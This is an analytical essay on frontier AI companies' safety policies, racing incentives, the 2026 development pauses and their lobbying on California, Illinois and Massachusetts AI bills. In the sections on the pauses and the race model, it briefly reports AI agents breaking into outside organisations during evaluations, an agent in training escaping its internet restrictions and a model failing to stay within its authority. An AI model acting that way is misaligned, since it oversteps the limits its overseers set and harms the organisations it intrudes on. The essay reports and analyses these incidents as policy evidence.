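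Version 2.0, in October 2024, gave Anthropic more discretion. The company replaced tests fixed in advance with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, and extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. It argued that the shorter interval had led staff to test often rather than thoroughly. It also disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests did not use basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. SaferAI, an organization that grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, and to 1.7 a year later.

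Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is about as advanced as Anthropic. Under the policy, Anthropic may still pause in other cases and would "strongly consider" doing so.

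Both promises cover only "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is automating the research. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second test is not met if AI dramatically speeds up progress but other sources of progress slow and the overall pace stays level. The company could therefore depend on AI for much of its research and still have no duty to delay.

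Anthropic's main reason for rewriting the policy is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Gallagher quotes a further reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, because finding them could force a ruinous slowdown. He does not believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

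Karnofsky's account is a good argument against a promise that would hurt the company so much to keep that its own testers have reason to avoid triggering it. But it also confirms Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht's 2024 prediction that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in the month it dropped the promise, and argues that investors' expectations of growth had made the promise impossible to keep. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it, since Anthropic's stated reason would have applied at any valuation.

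According to the same essay, GovAI largely accepted Anthropic's reasoning. It observed that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and thought an honest limit was better than a promise the company would not keep. It also warned that other developers had modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might weaken them too.

The new version does add some checks. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and give the full text to at least 200 employees. An outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or if the trust asks for one. Anthropic now lists its safety goals in a public "roadmap" that does not bind the company. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it has met some of these goals, including one for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards, which it completed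 in October 2026, almost three months early. The whole policy remains voluntary, because Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with SB 53.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had put the collective action problem into mathematical form a decade before Anthropic's first policy. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published their paper, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2013. In the model, several teams compete to build a transformative AI. Team *i* has a capability *cᵢ* and chooses a safety level *sᵢ* between 0 and 1. Its score is

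*cᵢ* − *sᵢ*

and the team with the highest score wins, so every unit of safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's safety level alone fixes the danger: disaster follows with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The term *e* stands for enmity, meaning how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

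Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader picks safety level *s* and the other team lets it win, that team can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and can then expect almost *s* − Δ. It holds back as long as

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leading team wants to win safely, so it chooses the highest safety level that keeps the other team from overtaking it. That level is Δ/*e*, capped at 1, where Δ is the size of the lead and *e* is how much the teams mind losing. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. With the same lead and *e* = 0.5, the chance falls to 40 percent. If neither team has a lead and they mind losing at all, safety drops to zero.

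Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams and greater enmity between them can raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more to winning than skill does. They also found that the danger rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. This counts against the hope that openness will slow the race, but the finding concerns openness about capability, not safety practices. A company that publishes how it guards its models does not necessarily reveal to its rivals how advanced those models are.

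#### Two firms and one safeguard

A simpler example with invented numbers shows how the same pressure affects support for a rule. Two equally capable firms can each adopt or skip a safeguard. The chance of disaster is 15 percent if the winner skipped the safeguard and 5 percent if the winner adopted it. Each firm has a 50 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice, but a firm that adopts the safeguard alone has only a 20 percent chance. Each firm values winning without a disaster at 1, its rival winning without a disaster at 0.2, and a disaster at 0.

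| What the two firms do | Firm's expected payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both skip the safeguard | 0.51 | 15% |
| Firm adopts it, rival skips it | 0.33 | 13% |
| Both adopt it | 0.57 | 5% |
| Firm skips it, rival adopts it | 0.72 | 13% |

The firm would not adopt the safeguard alone, because its payoff would fall from 0.51 to 0.33. It would support a rule requiring both firms to adopt it, because its payoff would then rise to 0.57. A firm can therefore sincerely lobby for a requirement that it refuses to adopt voluntarily.

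A firm may support a rule and still have reason to break it. As the last row of the table shows, once its rival obeys, the firm would do better by breaking the rule than by obeying it, with a payoff of 0.72. To deter this, the expected cost of breaking the rule must be at least 0.15 of the prize. If the prize is worth $100 billion, that is about $15 billion, or 15,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

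Anthropic goes further and argues that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. In the example, acting alone still reduces the danger slightly, from 15 to 13 percent. But the danger would rise if the rival were more careless and its victory carried a 25 percent chance of disaster. The overall danger would then be 20 percent if the firm skipped the safeguard and 21 percent if it adopted the safeguard alone, because the rival would win more often. With these numbers, acting alone increases the danger only if the rival's risk exceeds about 22 percent. Anthropic's argument therefore requires both a much more careless rival and a safeguard that gives up a large part of the firm's lead. Every company has an incentive to believe that its competitors are much more careless than it is, though this cannot be true for all of them.

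#### Where the model is weak

By assuming a single winner, the model overstates the pressure to neglect safety. Several companies sell comparable AI systems today, and one that releases a month late still has customers. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, and competitors copy them. His evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring, but if he is even partly right, some safeguards raise a company's score.

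Other assumptions make the race look safer than it is. In the model, a losing team's carelessness does no harm, but real AI systems can do harm before they are released. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. The teams in the model also know how dangerous their choices are and lose everything in a disaster, while real companies disagree about the danger and may survive a disaster that kills other people.

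The teams also choose only once, whereas real companies can watch one another, match a precaution and abandon it if others do not follow. Repeated choices can support cooperation that would fail in a single round, provided each company can check what the others are doing. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, says the company increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

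### The pauses of 2026

At least three companies slowed down in 2026 without a law requiring it.

In August, after the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's own finding that Astra might be Critical, the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. It also put its largest planned run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), dates the restart of that run to August 28. OpenAI also made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20 percent to the computing they need. The monitoring may be a larger burden than the pause, because it applies to every such run, while two weeks is about 4 percent of a year.

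OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that an agent in training had found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, and that OpenAI had also disclosed unauthorized access to government websites. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. Webtekno could not establish whether the pause was over by the end of November.

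Part of that cost may have been smaller than it seems. Earlier in September, OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because Astra was using so much computing power, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). If computing power was still short when training stopped, OpenAI could have sold some of what the pause freed.

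OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authority, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is stronger evidence of restraint than a training pause, because OpenAI had a nearly finished product to sell.

Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practices tasks. Weeks earlier, the company had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests. Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). At the time, Zuckerberg was implying that the industry did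 not need a general slowdown.

Anthropic's longest announced delay came on November 30, when it postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to safety-related work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused general releases of new advanced models.

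| Pause | Trigger | Length | Likely cost | Ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning (August) | Hugging Face break-in; Astra's cyber capability | Two weeks; largest run held until August 28 | Later releases, plus 20% more computing for top training runs | Yes |
| Anthropic, riskier training environments (August) | Break-ins during tests | Several weeks | Slower training; no figure | Unclear |
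| Meta, Muse model (by September) | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Delayed sales or use; no figure | Unclear |
| OpenAI, training and evaluation of top models (September) | Agents evaded restrictions | Open-ended | Lost research time, perhaps offset by freed capacity | Unclear in late November |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Failed internal tests | Open-ended | Sales from an October launch | Unclear |
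| Anthropic, pretraining (November) | No incident; a higher internal standard | At least six weeks | About $320 million if the release slips as far | No; start planned for January |

The $320 million estimate rests on the earlier assumption that a new model adds 5 percent to Anthropic's revenue. The delay could hurt Anthropic's competitive position more than its revenue. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up half its lead.

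*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on news of the delay. At a valuation of about $1.3 trillion, a rise of 1 percent is worth $13 billion, some 40 times the estimated loss of profit. Other news may have moved the shares, and shareholders' reaction to a six-week delay is weak evidence of how they would react to a six-month one. Still, the rise is evidence against the claim that a listed company cannot afford any delay.

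Most of the pauses followed break-ins, after which even a company that cared only about profit might stop for a while. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence that its leaders accept less risk than the law or their own policy allows, because by Amodei's account no incident forced it, and the policy's promises to delay apply only to highly capable models. But the delay also earned Anthropic public credit while the company was campaigning for rules that would slow its rivals.

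### Pacing the frontier

Amodei had called for a slowdown in September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside a laboratory with employee-like access. He also proposed that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic unilaterally committed to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI later made the same commitment.

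The race model would predict that division. Working with evaluators takes some staff time and gives up some secrecy, but it need not delay a model. Slowing down gives up part of a lead, so a company has reason to do it only if its rivals do too. Mowshowitz had read Anthropic's prospectus in the same way.

The November delay made that reading out of date. Anthropic also announced that it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, as a precaution against AI systems improving their successors without human involvement. Both steps are unilateral and short enough that Anthropic can take them without losing its competitive position. Amodei still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

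Even the least demanding step has proved hard to complete. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the laboratories have let evaluators in but have not given them everything an employee would see, because they want to protect their intellectual property. OpenAI has published its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has proposed it as a basis for shared limits. But the figures come from OpenAI's private code, so rivals cannot verify them, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories.

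## Which rules companies support and which they resist

A company that cannot check what its rivals do has reason to want a government to do it. Most of the leading American developers now ask for regulation of some kind, but they disagree about how much power outsiders should have. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the main policy statements of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in early November 2026. It left out xAI, whose views appear mainly in its owner Elon Musk's remarks and in its signature on the White House accord.

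### Positions on the five duties

Companies resist disclosure rules the least. Anthropic proposes the most extensive transparency rules of the five companies, and OpenAI wants every state to require a public safety framework, which both companies already publish. Microsoft proposed annual transparency reports in its 2023 blueprint, *Governing AI*. Meta's main statement, Mark Zuckerberg's essay *The Future Is for Everyone*, has almost nothing on public reporting.

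OpenAI also wants every state to require incident reports. Anthropic would give companies 15 days to report stolen model weights. That rule would close a gap in the California and New York laws if it applied even when no one was hurt. Both companies support legal protection for whistleblowers across the industry. Meta is the only one of the five that explicitly calls for cooperation with law enforcement on security incidents.

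Companies widely support outside evaluation, but mostly in limited forms. OpenAI lists independent audits third among the requirements it wants in every state law. Google proposes annual audits by established firms, with three procedural protections for the audited company. The auditors would at first check only whether the company had followed its own process. Anthropic proposes assigning assessors at random so that a company could not choose a lenient one. Meta does not mention audits in its statement, although it signed the White House accord, which provides for an external auditor.

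On liability, the clearest evidence is a dispute in Illinois, where OpenAI backed a bill to limit it and Anthropic opposed the same bill.

The companies differ most on whether the government should have the power to block a model's release. Anthropic wants a new federal agency that can test frontier models and stop the release of any that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Microsoft's blueprint would require a license to deploy a powerful model and another for the data center that trains it. OpenAI wants the Commerce Department's existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation to be the government's main testing body, but does not address whether the center could halt a release.

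Google proposes a new body, the Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), which the industry would fund and the government would supervise. A developer would self-certify any "significantly more capable" model to FARO before releasing it. Pielemeier and colleagues point out that Google presents this as certification, not as a discretionary power to block releases. Much would depend on who decides whether a model meets that threshold, because a developer that made this decision would also decide when it had to certify.

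Meta rejects the idea of review before release. Zuckerberg argues that even a month's delay could cause the United States to lose its lead. He proposes that companies instead give the government partly trained models and lend it technical staff during training. Officials would see models earlier than under most of the other plans, but they would have no opportunity to block a release.

OpenAI and Google made similar appeals to national competition in March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI plan. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argues that companies use such language strategically to escape oversight. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months, so he thinks a little extra speed won't produce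 a lasting lead. That evidence can also support Zuckerberg's position, because a one-month delay is a larger share of a short lead. But if the lead will disappear within months anyway, keeping it isn't worth giving up safety checks.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, calls the company's general approach to the states "reverse federalism". States would pass similar laws, which would become the basis of a national standard. The federal government would keep national security and highly technical review, while states led on child safety, energy and education. OpenAI wants other states to copy the Illinois law. If they all did, the national standard would probably start from an annual audit of whether each company follows its own framework, and anyone who wanted stricter rules would have to persuade Congress to go further than the states had.

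The table dates each position. A dash marks a duty on which the comparison by Pielemeier and colleagues records no position.

| Company | Disclosure | Incident reporting | Outside evaluation | Liability | Blocking power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Most extensive rules of the five | 15 days to report stolen weights | Randomly assigned assessors; backed evaluation every 120 days in Massachusetts (August) | Opposed the Illinois shield (April) | Agency that can block a release |
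| OpenAI (2026) | Public framework in every state | In every state | Audits on the Illinois model; opposed the Massachusetts plan (August) | Backed the Illinois shield (April) | Federal testing; no position on halting releases |
| Google (2026) | — | — | Annual audits of a company's own process; opposed the Massachusetts plan (by September) | — | Self-certification to FARO |
| Meta (2026) | — | Cooperation with law enforcement | Signed the accord that provides for an auditor (September) | — | Rejects review before release |
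| Microsoft (2023) | Annual reports | — | Testing as part of licensing | — | Licenses for models and data centers |
| xAI | — | — | Signed the same accord (September 2026) | — | Musk backed SB 1047 (August 2024) |

Microsoft's position is the oldest and may be out of date. When Microsoft published it, the company depended largely on OpenAI's models and was better known for its data centers than for training its own frontier models.

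### California, from SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have regulated what developers did as well as what they disclosed. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, a developer would have needed a full safety protocol before it started training and a way to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess the model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audit. SB 1047 would also have prohibited releasing or using any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

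OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. In August 2024 the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate the risks it covered. Google and Meta also objected. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to obey the bill, said that California should probably pass it.

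Anthropic first asked for changes to Wiener's California AI bill. Wiener revised it partly on the company's advice and dropped a proposed government oversight body, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). A smaller Board of Frontier Models remained. Dario Amodei then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. He counted among the benefits the duty to adopt safety protocols like those that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had. Anthropic had helped to reduce the government's power under the bill two years before it proposed an agency that could block releases.

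Newsom agreed that California needed safeguards but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing. He convened a group of experts, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to put their recommendations into law. SB 53 dropped most of the earlier bill's duties that could have stopped or delayed a model.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 after committee amendments, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
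|---|---|---|---|
| Unreasonably dangerous models | Release and use prohibited | No prohibition | No prohibition |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer discloses whether it has one | Not required |
| Outside audit | Annual | Annual from 2030 | None |
| New oversight body | Board of Frontier Models | None | None |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $100 million | $500 million |
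| Theft of weights | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable only after death or injury |

Legislators weakened SB 53 further in its last weeks as a bill. A September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reports that they removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. They also made companies' assessments of the risks from internal use of their models confidential. The July version would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but under the enacted law only the legislature can change the thresholds in that definition. One change made the law stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50.

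Penalties changed more between SB 1047 and SB 53 than any reporting rule did. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a $100 million penalty for a first violation, a hundred times the maximum in SB 53.

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened California's SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. Much of the open opposition came from trade groups, so it is hard to trace a particular cut to a particular company, and a company can benefit from the lobbying without publicly opposing the bill itself. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed it unless legislators amended it.

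Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reports that the company cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of what the law would require and argued that a mandate would stop rivals from abandoning their safety commitments to gain an edge. OpenAI and Meta spoke favorably of the law after Newsom signed it. Their statements are weaker evidence of support than Anthropic's endorsement, because by then opposing the law could achieve nothing.

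California's experience fits a wider pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills have failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. Companies may therefore seem more willing to accept regulation than they are, since few of the rules they would fight hardest become law.

### The Illinois liability shield

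In April 2026 OpenAI backed SB 3444, an Illinois bill to limit frontier developers' liability for catastrophes. According to Fortune (2026), a developer would not be liable if its model caused death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, even if the model had helped someone create or use a biological or nuclear weapon. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol.

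The bill would probably have covered OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to PPC Land, which drew on a report in Wired. A developer could skip the protocol for a new model if it did not "reasonably foresee any material difference" between the model and one that had already been evaluated. A company could use this exception to release a series of models, each only slightly different from the last, and end up with one very different from any that had been evaluated.

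The shield would also have given a rational company reason to spend less on preventing the largest disasters than on preventing slightly smaller ones. The company could still have had to pay if its model caused $900 million of damage, but would have owed nothing if the damage reached $1.1 billion. Bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose in an extreme disaster, and the shield would have lowered that limit to zero for companies that could afford to pay.

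Publishing a protocol would have required little of OpenAI, because it already had one. Anthropic also had one and stood to gain the same protection, but opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Illinois legislators then passed SB 315, the audit law that OpenAI now presents as a model for other states.

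Anthropic's opposition to the liability shield is evidence that it was not simply trying to reduce its own costs, but competitive motives could also explain it. Liability hurts careless companies more than careful ones, and Anthropic presumably believes it is more careful than OpenAI. Anthropic also sells itself as the safer company, so opposing the shield suited its marketing as well as its principles. Fortune describes the disagreement as the latest round in a feud between the two companies.

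### Outside evaluation in Massachusetts

Massachusetts came close to adopting a much stricter rule with little warning. The Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*, published in mid-July 2026, describes an economic development bill that required safety frameworks but only set up a commission to consider outside audits. A week later, senators amended the bill to require the audits. They passed it on July 23, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026). Under the same bill, the state would borrow $75 million to support AI development in Massachusetts.

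The amendment, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), has three main parts:

- A large developer must publish a report on the catastrophic risks of its models and update it at least every 180 days. The report must cover models that the company uses only internally if they are materially more capable than any it has released. It must also give enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the risk.
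- An auditor must check once a year whether the company has obeyed the law and followed its framework, much as in Illinois.
- At least every 120 days, an independent evaluator must assess the models themselves, including the company's most capable ones. The evaluator must judge each type of catastrophic risk and how far the models could automate AI research. It must also state whether it disagrees with the company's own risk report, and it publishes its findings itself.

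Evaluators must be financially independent of the company and disclose their funding to the attorney general. The company may pay them at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Their findings could embarrass a company, but *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the state could not use them to halt development.

Anthropic called a Massachusetts AI safety bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

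OpenAI told Ryan that frequent reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks legislators feared. The amendment gives this argument little support, because it sets a timetable for evaluations but does not require a company to wait for one before releasing a model. Evaluations would still take up staff time, and a company might choose to hold a model back rather than release it just before a critical report.

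Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection, which checks the brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. The comparison captures the difference in cost, but it also suggests that the Illinois audit would miss some dangers, just as checking a car's lights and wipers would miss a dangerous engine.

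Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), a summary of The Information's reporting, says that OpenAI asked legislators in letters on August 18 and 19 to copy Illinois, and later said it wanted the federal government to handle independent assessments. No federal law requires such assessments, so OpenAI's approach would leave the models themselves without a mandatory evaluation until Congress acted.

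Google objected that no testing standards exist yet, so a company could not know whether it had complied. This is the stronger objection, because the amendment's dates support it. Evaluations would become mandatory on January 1, 2027, at least for companies that already counted as large, and the first would be due by about the start of May. The attorney general would have a year after the act took effect to publish standards for evaluators. Companies would have 180 days to publish their first risk reports, so some evaluators might start work before there was a report to review. Later dates would fix this while keeping the evaluations.

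The dispute was unresolved at the end of November. Governor Maura Healey had left the AI rules out of her original proposal, and the House and Senate had to agree on a single text. NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026) reported that the economic development bill was still with a committee of six negotiators on November 16. The next day, Lisinski's *Lower your expectations* (2026) reported that the House majority leader did not expect the legislature to finish all 13 bills then in negotiation. About two weeks later, all 13 were still unfinished, according to Boston 25 News' *Mass. senator says Beacon Hill 'paralysis' is delaying energy affordability bill* (2026). Any that legislators do not pass by January 5, 2027 will expire. Even if the economic development bill passes, it may not include the evaluation rule, because the negotiators may drop it.

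### Four explanations

#### Avoiding cost

If companies only wanted to avoid costs, they would resist a rule in proportion to what it cost them. This explains why they were hostile to SB 1047 but accepted SB 53 more easily, why Meta objects to any review that could delay a release, and why OpenAI accepts an annual audit against its own framework but not frequent evaluation of its models.

It does not explain why Anthropic opposed a shield against its own liability and supported evaluations three times a year, or why Microsoft asked for licensing. Direct fees are also too small to account for OpenAI's resistance in Massachusetts. If each evaluation cost $5 million, three a year would cost $15 million, which Anthropic took in every two hours in the third quarter of 2026. An independent expert's public statement that the company had underestimated a risk would do the company more harm. Customers,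 investors and the lawyers of anyone the model later harmed would read it.

#### Raising rivals' costs

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in a 1983 article, *Raising Rivals' Costs*, that a company can profit from a rule that makes its whole industry more expensive to run. Let C be what the rule costs the company and G the profit it gains because its rivals become weaker. The company benefits if

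G > C

Large companies often meet this condition because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose a rule costs every covered company $50 million a year. That is 0.07 percent of revenue for Anthropic, at its third-quarter pace of about $68 billion a year, but 8 percent for a rival with revenue of $600 million. If the rival had to raise its prices and Anthropic gained 0.1 percent in sales as a result, Anthropic would earn about $55 million in added profit, more than the rule costs it.

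The revenue thresholds weaken the claim, which critics of AI regulation often base on this argument, that safety rules protect the biggest laboratories from start-ups. A company with revenue of $400 million and no large affiliate avoids the framework duty in California and the audit in Illinois, which gives it an advantage over its larger competitors. If legislators had wanted to protect incumbents, they would have lowered the threshold in SB 53, but between July and September 2025 they raised it from $100 million to $500 million, which exempted more small companies.

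The thresholds do not resolve every complaint from smaller companies. Cohere, a Canadian developer that competes with the largest laboratories for business customers, responded to those laboratories' calls for regulation with a post on who gets to define the rules for AI, which Pielemeier and colleagues cite as an example of pushback from competitors. Who writes the rules matters even to exempt companies, because they may grow past the threshold or find that their customers demand the same audits the law requires of larger firms. If the largest laboratories have designed those audits around their own practices, smaller companies will have to adapt to them. A licensing system like Microsoft's could harm small companies more than any of the state laws, depending on where it set its threshold.

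The argument works better among the largest developers. A rule that requires what Anthropic already does costs Anthropic almost nothing, but a rival of the same size that has neglected safety must pay to catch up. Anthropic argued that SB 53 would prevent rivals from gaining an edge by dropping their commitments. A company that sincerely feared a race to the bottom would say the same, so Anthropic's statement alone is not enough to distinguish self-interest from concern. A better test is whether the company also supports rules that would slow it down as much as its rivals. The agency Anthropic has proposed could block Anthropic's own next model. If Anthropic were ahead at the time, it would probably be the first company to face a block, and a competitor behind it would gain from the delay unless the agency held that competitor to the same standard.

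#### Limiting official discretion

Companies that fear unpredictable officials are likely to prefer duties with limits that are clear in advance. That preference explains Google's positions better than cost does. Google is willing to certify its models and submit to annual audits, but it wants procedural protections, opposes evaluation without agreed standards, and would replace a government veto with self-certification. Anthropic raised similar objections to New York's RAISE Act in 2025, when its co-founder Jack Clark complained that some definitions were unclear and that the state might penalize a company without first letting it correct a deficient plan.

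Anthropic's proposed agency is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Someone would have to judge whether a risk was "significant", and after its dispute with the Department of War, Anthropic has more reason than most companies to fear that judgment. Meta's plan fits poorly too. Meta appears to mind the delay more than the scrutiny, since a company worried about officials would not normally offer them unfinished models and its own staff.

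#### Sincere belief

People who think that AI could kill large numbers of people should want strong rules, even if those rules put them at some disadvantage. Anthropic's positions in 2026 fit this better than any other developer's, and Musk's support for SB 1047 fits it too. Anthropic's support for stronger rules also grew as the danger became clearer, especially after models broke into outside organizations in 2026. But by then Anthropic also had enough revenue to absorb almost any compliance cost, which it did not have in 2024.

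OpenAI also warns of catastrophic risks, yet it backed a bill that would have removed its liability for catastrophes. OpenAI can sincerely hold both positions only if it thinks that lawsuits over catastrophes do little to improve safety, and it would need to justify that view.

Sincerity is a weak explanation for a company's position on regulation because it can fit almost any position. Zuckerberg may sincerely believe that spreading powerful AI widely is safer than letting a few companies or officials control it. If so, his opposition to review before release is as sincere as Anthropic's support for a veto. Sincerity helps explain a company's position only when that position goes against the company's interests.

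### Do companies back only what they already do?

The four explanations share the hypothesis that companies support duties they already perform and resist those that add delay, liability or outside control. The table compares this hypothesis with the clearest cases.

| Company and rule | Prediction | What the company did | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on SB 1047 (2024) | Resist | Opposed it | Yes |
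| Anthropic on SB 1047 (2024) | Resist | Won changes, then gave cautious support | Partly |
| Musk on SB 1047 (2024) | Resist | Backed it | No |
| Anthropic on SB 53 (2025) | Support | Endorsed it | Yes |
| OpenAI on the Illinois shield (2026) | Support | Backed it | Yes |
| Anthropic on the Illinois shield (2026) | Support | Opposed it | No |
| OpenAI and Google on Massachusetts (2026) | Resist | Opposed it | Yes |
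| Anthropic on Massachusetts (2026) | Resist | Backed it | No |
| Meta on review before release (2026) | Resist | Rejected it | Yes |
| Microsoft on licensing (2023) | Resist | Proposed it | No |
| Anthropic on an agency with blocking power (2026) | Resist | Proposed it | No |

The hypothesis describes OpenAI, Google and Meta well. OpenAI's call for audits in every state is a partial exception because an audit brings in an outsider. But the audits it favors would hold a company only to its own framework. Anthropic took three of the five positions that don't fit the hypothesis, all in 2026.

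These failures are not equally significant. Congress has not acted on Microsoft's and Anthropic's proposals for blocking power, so the proposals have not yet burdened either company, and a company can earn goodwill by asking for a strict law that it does not expect to get. Musk supported SB 1047 when it had a real chance of becoming law, but he did not say that xAI would adopt the bill's safeguards if it failed.

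Massachusetts is a harder test because the Senate had passed the bill, and the evaluations could have become mandatory within about five months. Anthropic may still have had less to lose than OpenAI. Its own policy already required a risk report every three to six months, so the bill's 180-day interval would have added little. The evaluations would have been a larger change, because the policy required outside review only in limited circumstances. Anthropic endorsed the bill in August and promised in September to admit embedded evaluators. OpenAI made the same promise soon afterward, a few weeks after asking Massachusetts not to require outside evaluation of its models. Unlike a requirement in state law, these promises were voluntary, and the companies could withdraw them.

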